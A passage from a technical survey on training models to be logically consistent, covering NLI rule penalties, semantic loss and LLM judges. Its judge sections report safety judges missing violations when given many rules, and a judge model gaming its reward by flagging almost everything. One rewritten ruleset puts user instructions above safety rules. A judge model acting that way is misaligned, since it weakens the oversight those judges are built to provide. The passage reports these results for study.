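ESIM's gain on SNLI amounts to about 30 of the roughly 10,000 test pairs. Even that gain may not come from the rules, because the "before" networks did not get the ten extra training passes. Li and colleagues controlled for this in 2019 by giving BERT a second round of ordinary training. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on SNLI and 0.5 on MultiNLI without any rules, about as much as ESIM gained with them. The match may be a coincidence, since BERT is a different model, but the result shows that extra training alone can produce gains of this size.

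Minervini and Riedel think accuracy stayed flat because networks can score well on these datasets by exploiting quirks in how people wrote the sentences. Li and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the test sets do not measure consistency. SNLI's test set contains each pair in only one order, so correcting a model's answer for the reverse order does not raise its accuracy.

### Hard cases and how to choose them

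The hard test sets that Minervini and Riedel built test whether a model follows the rules, because they contain the sentence pairs on which a given network was most inconsistent, each in both orders. The percentages they report for the 100 hardest cases chosen with DAM or ESIM are consistent with a total of 192 labelled pairs, or 96 sentence pairs in both orders.

On the cases chosen with DAM, DAM's own accuracy rose from 47.40% to 83.33%. Much of this gain probably comes from how the cases were chosen, because on pairs whose two labels conflict, DAM can get at most about half of the answers right before the new training, however good it is elsewhere.

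If a network is scored only on the pairs it got wrong, almost any change to it would raise its score. Suppose a network gets a random 10% of pairs wrong, and a different 10% each time it is trained from scratch. Its accuracy on the pairs it got wrong is 0% by definition. Retraining with the same method would produce a network that gets 90% of those pairs right, although it is no better overall.

The effect is large here. ESIM scored 72.40% on DAM's hard cases without any training on the rules, though it is only about one point more accurate than DAM on SNLI as a whole. Switching to a similar network therefore recovers 25 of the 36 points that DAM gained from that training.

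A fairer test uses cases chosen with another network, because neither version of DAM then had any part in the choice. The table shows all nine combinations for the 100 hardest cases, before and after training on the rules:

| Network tested | Cases chosen with DAM | Cases chosen with ESIM | Cases chosen with cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.40% → 83.33% | 55.73% → 71.35% | 81.50% → 93.00% |
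| ESIM | 72.40% → 89.06% | 52.08% → 78.12% | 87.00% → 96.50% |
| cBiLSTM | 56.25% → 85.42% | 47.92% → 73.96% | 51.50% → 92.50% |

On the cases chosen with ESIM, DAM gained 16 points instead of 36. On the larger set of ESIM's 1,000 hardest cases, it gained 9 points, from 60.88% to 70.05%. The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 79.6%, is for cBiLSTM on the cases chosen with that same model.

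The gains on other networks' cases are still substantial, and all six are positive. They are gains in accuracy against human labels, so they can't come from satisfying the rules vacuously. The networks seem to have learned something real about reversed pairs. It is harder to say how much this would help on reversed pairs in general, since these sets contain only cases on which some network contradicted itself.

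### Consistency with few labels

If rules can stand in for missing data, they should help most when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues tested this by training BERT on 1%, 5%, 20% or 100% of the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI combined. The smallest share is about 9,400 labelled pairs. They did not search for violations. Their penalties applied to three fixed collections of inputs:

- the labelled pairs in reverse order, for the symmetry of contradiction;
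- 100,000 unlabelled pairs of photo captions in both orders, also for symmetry;
- 100,000 unlabelled triples of captions, for the four transitivity rules.

The table compares BERT after two rounds of ordinary training with BERT after a second round that included all the penalties. The violation rates are conditional.

| Labels used | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry violations | Transitivity violations |
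|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.3% → 80.6% | 71.0% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 34.0% | 12.8% → 10.4% |
| 5% | 85.3% → 85.4% | 77.4% → 77.2% | 67.1% → 31.0% | 13.7% → 7.9% |
| 20% | 87.9% → 88.1% | 80.7% → 80.9% | 64.0% → 29.6% | 14.5% → 5.7% |
| 100% | 90.3% → 90.2% | 84.0% → 84.2% | 59.7% → 25.5% | 15.2% → 4.2% |

BERT broke both rules less often when trained with the penalties on 1% of the labels than when trained without penalties on all the labels. Using a hundred times as many labels lowered symmetry violations only from 75.0% to 59.7% and slightly raised transitivity violations, so labels are evidently a poor way to teach these rules. The explanation for WN18, that a model learns the rules from enough data, does not carry over to NLI.

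Accuracy, however, did not improve even with the fewest labels. The largest change in the table is 0.3 points. This partly reflects how Li and colleagues tuned the method, because they chose the penalty weights by accuracy on held-out labelled pairs, and larger weights made accuracy significantly worse. They also chose much smaller weights when labels were scarce. For the caption triples, the weight was 0.000001 with 1% of the labels and 0.001 with all of them, which may be why transitivity improved least where labels were fewest.

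Some of the gain in consistency came from the drift towards "neutral" described earlier: many conflicts disappeared because BERT no longer predicted a contradiction. In one run with all the labels, the number of caption pairs with conflicting predictions for the two orders fell from 16,091 to 1,302 out of 100,000. The number that BERT labelled a contradiction in both orders also fell, from 10,712 to 4,025.

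### Rules about unlabelled images

Fischer and colleagues did get higher accuracy by applying a rule to unlabelled data. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with labels for 20% of the training images and no labels for another 60%. The classes form 20 groups, such as people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) or trees. The rule required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or 1, so the network had to assign each image to one group.

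| Training | Accuracy | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 45.20% | 74.80% |
| Labelled images, plus the rule on unlabelled images | 47.40% | 90.85% |

This experiment did not use search either. The rule does not specify which group an image belongs to, so a network could satisfy it by being confidently wrong. The rule probably helps because the network's best guess is usually right, and training with the rule makes the network more confident in that guess. If so, the gain may come more from confidence than from knowledge of the groups. Training with the classes shuffled into random groups would separate the two effects, but Fischer and colleagues do not report such a test.

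Rules can even replace labels if they determine the answer. In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict the distance from one point in a graph to every other point, using 300 random graphs of 15 points and no labels. Their rules required that:

- the starting point has distance 0 and no distance is negative;
- a point is at most one step further away than any of its neighbours;
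- a point other than the start has a neighbour exactly one step closer.

Only the true distances satisfy all of these rules. The second rule prevents any distance from being longer than the shortest path. The third lets us step from any point to a closer neighbour until we reach the start, so no distance can be shorter than the shortest path either. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained with labels. Predicting a distance of 1 everywhere gave an error of 0.668.

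The rule that contradiction is symmetric is far less informative, because it links two answers without determining either. The rules on FB122 lie in between, because they determine an answer only when the graph already contains the facts in the rule's body.

### Searching versus sampling

Li and colleagues' penalties worked without an adversary, so the adversarial search may not be worth the extra computation. Minervini and colleagues objected to using random entities because those entities may already satisfy the rule, but they did not test their own method without the search.

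They compared their method with KALE, which samples entities instead of searching, and ComplEx with their penalty did far better on FB122, with an overall MRR of 0.698 against 0.523. That comparison says little about the search, since ComplEx without any rules already scored 0.641 and KALE builds on TransE, which scored 0.480. Minervini and colleagues therefore also compare relative improvements over each base model and report that theirs are larger. This is true for some measures and false for others:

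| Method and base model | MRR, all facts | Correct answer in top three, all facts | MRR, facts not implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALE on TransE (sampled) | +9.0% | +3.9% | +9.8% |
| Adversarial sets on DistMult (searched) | +7.5% | +4.9% | +5.4% |
| Adversarial sets on ComplEx (searched) | +8.9% | +6.5% | +2.7% |

KALE also changes the embeddings of the entities it samples, which might explain why it helped more with facts outside the rules. Because the base models differ, as do the parameters the penalty affects, we cannot attribute any of these gaps to the search.

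Replacing the approximate search with exact formulas did not clearly improve results either. On FB122's implied facts, ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.954 with the formulas and 0.984 with the approximate search, while DistMult reached 0.933 and 0.948. But some of FB122's rules have two atoms in the body, and no formula covers those, so the two versions may not have enforced the same rules.

How much a search can add depends on how often random inputs break the rule. Li and colleagues counted how many of their inputs had a positive loss during the first pass of training with all the labels. For the symmetry of contradiction, 97.6% of the unlabelled caption pairs did, because the loss is zero only when the two probabilities are exactly equal. The model can therefore learn from random inputs under this rule and this loss. For transitivity, only 6.8% of the caption triples had a positive loss, so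 the model learned nothing from more than nine in ten of them.

Searching should find violations more efficiently than random sampling when violations are rare. As a rough estimate, suppose a search takes ten gradient steps to find one violation, and that scoring at least ten random triples takes about the same computation. If 7% of random triples violate the rule, ten triples contain 0.7 violations on average, so sampling is nearly as good. If only 0.1% do, finding one violation takes about 1,000 random triples, and searching takes much less computation. A search may also find larger violations. But when violations are that rare, removing them will hardly change the results on an ordinary test set. The benefit would appear mainly in tests that also search for violations, as in the drone experiments described earlier.

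The choice of sampled points also determines where the model obeys the rule. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) reports that earlier methods applied the monotonicity penalty either to training points or to random points, and that the resulting models were monotonic in only a small part of the input space. The paper proposes mixing training points with random ones to cover the space between them.

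The problem comes from the number of inputs. Suppose a model has 100 inputs and the data occupy the middle half of each input's range. A uniformly random point then falls inside the data's region with probability ½¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A penalty on random points would therefore practically never test the model where the data are, but using only training points would limit the test to that region. The same choice arises with an adversary that starts from training points and moves outwards, because the size of the allowed region limits how far from the data it can search. The closest thing here to a comparison on one model comes from Fischer and colleagues, who enforced a rule about cars, trucks and dogs with and without a search, but the two versions also differed in strictness.

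### When a penalty should reduce errors

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical analysis of when such a penalty should help. It considers a classifier and a rule that forbids some labels for each input. Let R be the model's expected error, measured as the probability it gives to wrong labels, and let V be the probability it gives to forbidden labels. Training with the penalty minimises R + λV.

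The penalty has a cost, which follows in three steps:

1. The penalised model has the lowest possible total, so its R + λV is at most that of the best-fitting model, the one with the lowest error.
2. The penalised model's V cannot be lower than V_min, the lowest value that any available model achieves.
3. Therefore R(penalised) ≤ R(best-fitting) + λ × (V(best-fitting) − V_min).

Suppose the best-fitting model has an error of 10% and gives 4% of its probability to forbidden labels, and the least any available model can give them is 1%. With λ = 2, the penalty can raise the error to as much as 10% + 2 × 3% = 16%. The error can rise even when the rule is always true, if no available model can both obey it and fit the data as well, as with DistMult and transitivity. If the best-fitting model already violates the rule as little as possible, the penalty does not raise the error.

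A flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small training set, which makes its error on new data higher than its training error. The penalty helps because it guarantees that V is at most V_min + 1/λ, which rules out some models and so leaves fewer ways to fit these patterns. This benefit shrinks as labelled data grow, because there is less overfitting to prevent, but the possible harm stays the same. The declining gains on WN18 are consistent with this.

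Wang and colleagues also show that the benefit is greater when fewer models come close to the lowest violation. A rule that many bad models satisfy does little to narrow the choice of model. For example, the four transitivity rules for NLI allow 21 of the 27 ways to label three pairs of sentences, so it is unsurprising that enforcing them did not raise accuracy.

The benefit can also be small when the rule looks informative. Wang and colleagues analyze a linear classifier under a rule that always forbids one particular label. Their bound on the model's capacity to overfit falls by at most 2.6% with ten labels and 9.2% with three. These figures are for an upper bound, so the real reduction could be larger or smaller.

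Wang and colleagues' theory uses the average violation on unlabelled inputs and does not cover an adversary. Their argument that the penalty can increase error still applies, because its three steps work for any penalty, including the largest violation that exists. The largest violation is never smaller than the average, so a model that fits the data well may be much further from the minimum, and its error could then rise more. Their argument that the penalty can help is harder to extend, because they estimate violations from random samples.

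The penalty was compared with another way to use a rule, correcting the model's answers when it makes a prediction. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to entailment, 0.2 to neutral and 0.3 to contradiction, and a rule forbids contradiction. Removing the forbidden label and rescaling the others raises entailment to 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71. If the rule is always true, this correction never makes the model worse, and it helps more when the model violated the rule more.

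For rules with exceptions, a softer correction lowers the score of forbidden labels without removing them. It can reduce the cross-entropy loss only if the model gives these labels more probability than the rate at which they are correct. If a rule is wrong for 10% of people, the correction can help a model that gives forbidden labels 20% of its probability, but not one that gives them 5%. Training with a large penalty can push a model below the true rate of exceptions. If some available model never breaks the rule, a λ of 10 or more guarantees that V is at most 10%, so the correction cannot reduce the loss in this example.

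Correcting answers is harder for the rules in most of these experiments. Transitivity links the answers about many pairs, so the system has to find the best consistent set for all of them at once, and it has to do so for every prediction. A penalty adds computation only during training.

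## Training large language models to agree with themselves

An inconsistency loss needs a score for every atom and a gradient for every score. These are impractical to compute exactly when a language model writes out its reasoning before answering "yes", because the probability of "yes" is a sum over every text the model could have written first. Researchers sample an answer instead, but a sampled "yes" stays "yes" when the parameters change slightly, so a loss computed from it has no gradient.

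If the model answers in one word without reasoning, researchers can read that word's probability and train on a loss as before. Otherwise, they usually reward the model for consistent answers or train it on examples built to be consistent.

### Gradients for one-word answers

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, asked models questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and recorded the probability of "yes". They trained the models with the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) had defined for neural networks in general. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the answers obey a logical rule when each answer is drawn independently with the probability the model gives it.

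Answers to an implication break it only if the body is true and the head false. With probabilities a and b, the loss is therefore −log(1 − a(1 − b)), which is the loss Rocktäschel and colleagues applied to entity pairs in 2015. For the earlier transitivity example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, it is:

−log(1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = −log 0.496 = 0.70

The semantic loss depends only on which combinations of answers obey the rule, so, unlike a loss based on the product t-norm, it doesn't change when a condition is written twice. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. Calanzone and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling each rule into a compact arithmetic circuit, which took 2.5 milliseconds for their rules. Rules about whole passages of text are harder to handle, so *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023)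 approximates the loss around one text sampled from the model.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. In the main comparison, they left out of training every fact that appears only as the conclusion of a rule, so the model had to infer those facts from the rules. The F1 score combines precision and recall on the true facts, and a perfect score is 1.

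| Training of Macaw-Large | F1 on test facts | Implications obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Facts without the heads, ordinary loss | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Facts without the heads, semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% of all facts, ordinary loss | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all facts, semantic loss | 0.95 | 0.98 |

About 90% of the facts are false, and the model trained with the ordinary loss on the reduced set learned to answer "false" to nearly everything, which the rules prevented. Once training included most of the heads, the rules no longer helped, much as on WN18.

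A second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, shows that training a model to follow one logical rule can do little to help it follow another. Under the negation rule, exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" is true.

| Rules in the training of Llama-2-7B | F1 on facts | Implications obeyed | Negation obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
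| Implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implications alone, the model gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Its answers to the plain statements were nearly all correct, so nearly all its answers to the negated ones must have been wrong. Training on both rules largely fixed this, but F1 on the facts was much lower than with implications alone. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 52 to 62.

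The method loops over a fixed list of rules applied to known entities rather than searching for violations. Some of the benefit still carried over to new entities. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on properties of six classes, such as dog and boat, and tested it on 432 narrower classes. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and the share of implications its answers satisfied rose from 0.63 to 0.80. But consistency on contrapositives ("what is not an animal is not a dog") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

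### Judging one rule and judging fifty-seven

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges usually reason before giving a verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models whether an AI's response broke any of 57 rules of conduct, such as "Be warm" and "Do not encourage self-harm". They simplified these rules from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

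A judge answers "yes" (there is a violation), "unsure" or "no", which count as 1, ½ and 0. The logical rule under test concerns these verdicts:

verdict on the ruleset = most severe verdict on any single conduct rule

Liao and colleagues checked each response against all 57 conduct rules in one call and against each rule in a separate call, for a total of 58 calls per check. In one case, a parent had asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response gave doses and suggested trying it. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violations when given all 57.

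The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of responses with two conduct rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Nearly every significant shift was towards more lenient verdicts under the full ruleset. When the judges had to write a verdict on every conduct rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the most severe on their list, but the listed verdicts differed from those they gave in separate calls. Writing the list did not reliably reduce inconsistency, which fell from 0.628 to 0.472 for GPT-OSS-120B but rose from 0.586 to 0.615 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

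Part of the gap may come from taking the maximum. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation of each conduct rule 2% of the time, independently of the other rules. Over 57 rules, it will report at least one violation in 1 − 0.98⁵⁷ = 68% of harmless responses. Liao and colleagues checked for the effect of random variation by taking the median of five verdicts each time, and the rates barely changed. That check would not catch a judge that repeats the same mistake on a given response, so the single-rule verdicts may still be too strict.

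### The reward and its anchor

When the two kinds of verdict conflict, either could be wrong. Liao and colleagues chose to change the ruleset verdict, though they say that changing the single-rule verdicts would be equally valid. Before training, they asked Gemma-4-31B about each conduct rule twice for every training scenario and stored the answers. The most severe of these single-rule verdicts is the anchor, which stays fixed throughout training.

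The stored answers sometimes disagree, so the reward for a ruleset verdict is the estimated probability that it equals the anchor. Here is the calculation for three conduct rules:

| Conduct rule | Stored verdicts | Share that are not "yes" | Share that are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no, no | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes, no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | no, unsure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

- "Yes" earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the chance that at least one verdict is "yes".
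- "Unsure" earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the chance that none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure".
- "No" earns 0.25, the chance that all are "no".

Answering "yes" earns the highest reward even though four of the six stored verdicts are "no". Adding more conduct rules strengthens the bias toward "yes". If three of the 57 rules each have one stray "yes", answering "yes" earns at least 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

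The training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Gemma writes eight answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The gradient passes through the probability of the text Gemma wrote, not through the logical rule. The reward also includes smaller bonuses for listing a verdict on every conduct rule (0.1) and for giving an overall verdict that matches the list (0.3).

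The same parameters produce both kinds of verdict, so training on the ruleset can also shift the single-rule verdicts. Gemma would then agree with verdicts it no longer gives. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues replay single-rule answers from the untrained model and compare the two models' probabilities at each token. If p₀ is the old probability of a possible next token and p the new one, the penalty is:

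Σ p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

If the old model gave "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 when the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.76 when it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. GRPO normally applies a penalty of this kind to the prompts it trains on, but Liao and colleagues switched that off because those answers were supposed to change. The replay penalty serves the same purpose as the data loss in earlier methods, but it preserves the model's old verdicts whether or not they were right.

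### What the training changed

Gemma trained on 4,115 scenarios drawn from existing collections of conversations, without any search for violations. On 500 other scenarios, its inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Ruleset verdicts changed in 36.4% of cases. Single-rule verdicts changed in 3.7%, or about two conduct rules per scenario, but the most severe single-rule verdict changed in only 7.2% of cases. Gemma's reasoning about the ruleset also grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200 and covered individual conduct rules in more depth.

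The test used new scenarios but the same 57 conduct rules as training, so the result does not show that Gemma would be more consistent on another ruleset. Liao and colleagues had first tried ordinary fine-tuning on consistent answers, but these were hard to collect because the models rarely produced them, and the trained models did poorly on new scenarios.

The same recipe also made Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, much more consistent, but it then answered "yes" to almost every question about the ruleset. A judge that objects to almost every response is of little use, and this result is close to vacuous satisfaction. Always answering "yes" matches the anchor whenever any of the 57 single-rule verdicts is "yes", so it was probably an easy way to earn the reward. The replay penalty could not prevent this because it protects only the single-rule verdicts.

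The logical rule itself is also open to dispute. Courts read a statute as a whole, and a provision can mean something different beside its neighbours. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". A long answer may break that rule when the rule is read alone, but be acceptable when it is read beside "Be thorough but efficient".

This defence is weaker for prohibitions. In one scenario, a response told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged this a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule, but "safe behavior" when given all the rules. Liao and colleagues also tested the judges with OpenAI's ranking of the rules, counting missed violations only for rules at the top level. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios.

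### RuleForge

Liao and colleagues also tried keeping the judge fixed and rewriting the ruleset. Their program for this, RuleForge, does search for difficult cases. Its objective has the same form as minimax training, with the wording of the ruleset in place of the model's parameters:

minimise [ max over scenarios of ambiguity + λ × departure from the original intent ]

Ambiguity is how much a panel of twelve judges disagrees, measured by the entropy of their verdicts. Each judge was Gemma with a different instruction for interpreting rules. The entropy is 0 when all twelve verdicts agree, 0.41 bits when they split 11–1, and 1 bit when they split 6–6.

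Two language-model agents take turns:

1. The scenario generator writes conversations, learns how ambiguous each one was, and keeps the most ambiguous.
2. The rule amender proposes several revised rulesets and keeps the one with the best combination of low average ambiguity on those scenarios and faithfulness to the original intent.
3. Once the ruleset is clear enough on the collected scenarios, the generator adds harder ones.

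Liao and colleagues ran this ten times and tested the two revised rulesets with the highest training rewards. Of 500 new scenarios, the two rulesets changed 17.8% and 21.4% from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent. The net improvement is about half of what training the judge achieved.

Both revised rulesets add explicit priorities and exceptions. In one, "Be warm" becomes a request for a friendly tone unless the user's prompt indicates otherwise. A conduct rule with exceptions is harder to break even when the judge sees it alone, so some of the improvement may come from milder verdicts on single rules. The experiment compares the revisions only with the original ruleset, so it is unknown how much the search contributed.

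A clearer ruleset is not necessarily better. One of the two rulesets tells the judge to put the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules when they conflict. It received no penalty for departing from the original intent. Liao and colleagues consider it a valid reading of a ruleset that had no priorities, but they say people should check everything RuleForge writes.

### Matching the reasoning as well as the verdict

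*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a training signal at every token, whereas a reward gives one number for a whole page of text. The judges grade a response on several criteria, either one per call or all in a single call. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts both ways on only 36% of medical conversations. Repeated runs agreed with each other at least 98% of the time, so the difference was not noise.

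During training, the judge (the student) writes an evaluation that covers all the criteria. A slowly updated copy of the judge (the teacher) then processes the analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in its prompt. At every token, the loss grows with the difference between the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible next tokens, so the gradient reaches the reasoning as well as the outcome. The teacher has the same role as Liao and colleagues' frozen anchor, except that it changes during training.

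Yu and colleagues shuffle the criteria at random and sometimes add irrelevant ones, but they do not search for the arrangement that causes the most disagreement. On scientific questions, the share of responses on which every verdict matched rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-14B only on the scientific questions also raised the agreement between its two modes on other material, from 72.2% to 82.0% on general instructions and from 87.4% to 89.0% on medical conversations. Training did not always help, and Qwen3-32B became slightly less consistent on the medical conversations after being trained on them.

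### Building consistent training examples

A model can also be made more consistent by making its training data consistent. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took people's choices between pairs of summaries and reversed 10% of them to imitate careless labelling. They then scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranked the summaries by score. Suppose A beats B and D, both of which beat C, but C beats A. The scores are ⅓ for A, 0 for B and D, and −⅓ for C. The ranking puts A above C, so C's win over A is reversed. Finally, they generated every comparison that the ranking implies, which roughly doubled the data.

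They trained three copies of Llama-3-8B and tested them on 200 sets of summaries:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice in either order | Consistent when asked which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
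| Repaired comparisons and their negations | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity came from ordinary training on imperfect data, and repairing the data added 3.5 points. The model became consistent under negation only when the data included negated questions, as with Calanzone and colleagues' rules. The procedure uses existing comparisons and does not test the model to find where it contradicts itself.

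*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) has the model write its own training examples. Given a seed statement, the model generates statements that follow from it and others that contradict it, then estimates how likely each is to be true. The procedure selects the most probable set of truth values that contains no contradiction and trains the model on the result.

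For example, suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives two consequences of the seed probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.3. If the seed is true, both consequences must be true:

- all three true: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036
- all three false: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224

The procedure therefore labels the seed false, although the model favoured it at first. This method lets related statements influence which answer to change, whereas the inconsistency losses described earlier split a correction by a fixed formula. It searches over truth values, and the model samples the statements instead of searching for those on which it is most inconsistent.

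Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about well-known things. Its accuracy was 71.7% when prompted with four examples and 83.5% after training on statements it had generated and labelled itself. Training on the seed statements alone, without the implications and contradictions generated from them, gave 80.0%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the implications and contradictions may have added little. Checking them for consistency did seem to matter, since accuracy was only 77.5% without that step. The model had not trained on the test claims, so the gain extends to unseen facts.

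### Whether consistent answers are more accurate

If a rule is true, the rate at which a model contradicts it sets a minimum on the model's error rate. For example, if a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to a statement and its negation in 20% of pairs, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since a model that answers both questions in every pair wrongly never contradicts itself.

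Liu and colleagues reworded a comparison prompt ten times and found that the versions on which a model depended less on the order of the options generally also brought its choices closer to people's. Transitivity was a less useful sign of agreement with people when comparing different models. When judging the coherence of summaries, Mistral-7B had no cycles in 95.1% of groups and agreed with people 63.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 had no cycles in 82.5% of groups but agreed with people slightly more often, at 66.3%.

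A system can also use contradictions to decide when not to answer. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, had models judge factual claims and abstain when their verdicts were inconsistent or uncertain. The average F1 score rose by about 6 percentage points without any addition to the models' knowledge, but the system answered fewer questions.

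Training for consistency moves some answers towards others, so its effect on accuracy depends on which were better to begin with. Yu and colleagues' results let us check this, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the truth on the medical conversations:

| Judge | Single-criterion verdicts that match GPT-4.1, before training | All-in-one verdicts that match GPT-4.1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
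| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

Qwen3-8B's single-criterion verdicts were worse than its other verdicts, and training made the others almost as bad. In the two larger Qwen models, the single-criterion verdicts were better than the others, and the match improved slightly with training. Llama does not fit this pattern, and GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. Liao and colleagues could not run even this test on their judges because there is no agreed list of correct verdicts for the 57 conduct rules, so it is unknown whether the 36.4% of verdicts that changed are better or worse.

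Akyürek and colleagues give a condition under which a model can improve from its own text. They analyse a simplified procedure in which the model writes one question and answer, uses it as a hint for a second question, and trains on the result:

1. Suppose the hint is correct with probability at least p.
2. Suppose a correct hint raises the chance of a right answer, on average, to at least 1/p times its old value.
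3. The chance of a right answer after training is then at least p × (old chance / p), which is the old chance.

If 80% of hints are correct and the model used to answer a question correctly half the time, correct hints must raise its accuracy to at least 62.5% to avoid an overall loss in accuracy. Consistency is not part of this argument, which requires reliable, informative hints. A model with many false beliefs may not produce them.

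To be useful, the rule also has to exclude mistakes a model could plausibly make. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied the semantic loss to neural networks on 18 tasks, using rules written by language models. Even where the rules were correct, the average F1 score changed by no more than 0.02. Most of the gains came on the most constrained tasks, reaching 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' analysis, in which a rule helps more when fewer models come close to satisfying it.

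In forecasting, correcting inconsistent probabilities can guarantee a better score. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes ArbitrageForecaster, an algorithm that adjusts a model's forecasts without retraining it. It is named after arbitrage, in which a bettor uses inconsistent odds to profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. The logarithmic score adds up, over both questions, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Changing the forecasts to 0.604 and 0.396 improves this score by about 0.04 whether or not the event happens.

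The guaranteed gain is small because the original forecasts were only moderately inconsistent. The new forecast of 60% may still be badly wrong. The guarantee also covers only the questions that the algorithm corrects together. If the algorithm applied several checks in turn, the last would have the most influence, so it weights them. Even a single check can fail again after the correction, because the algorithm corrects its forecast for "not P" using a forecast for "not not P", and the underlying model may give that a different probability from P. Applying the correction recursively is meant to fix this.
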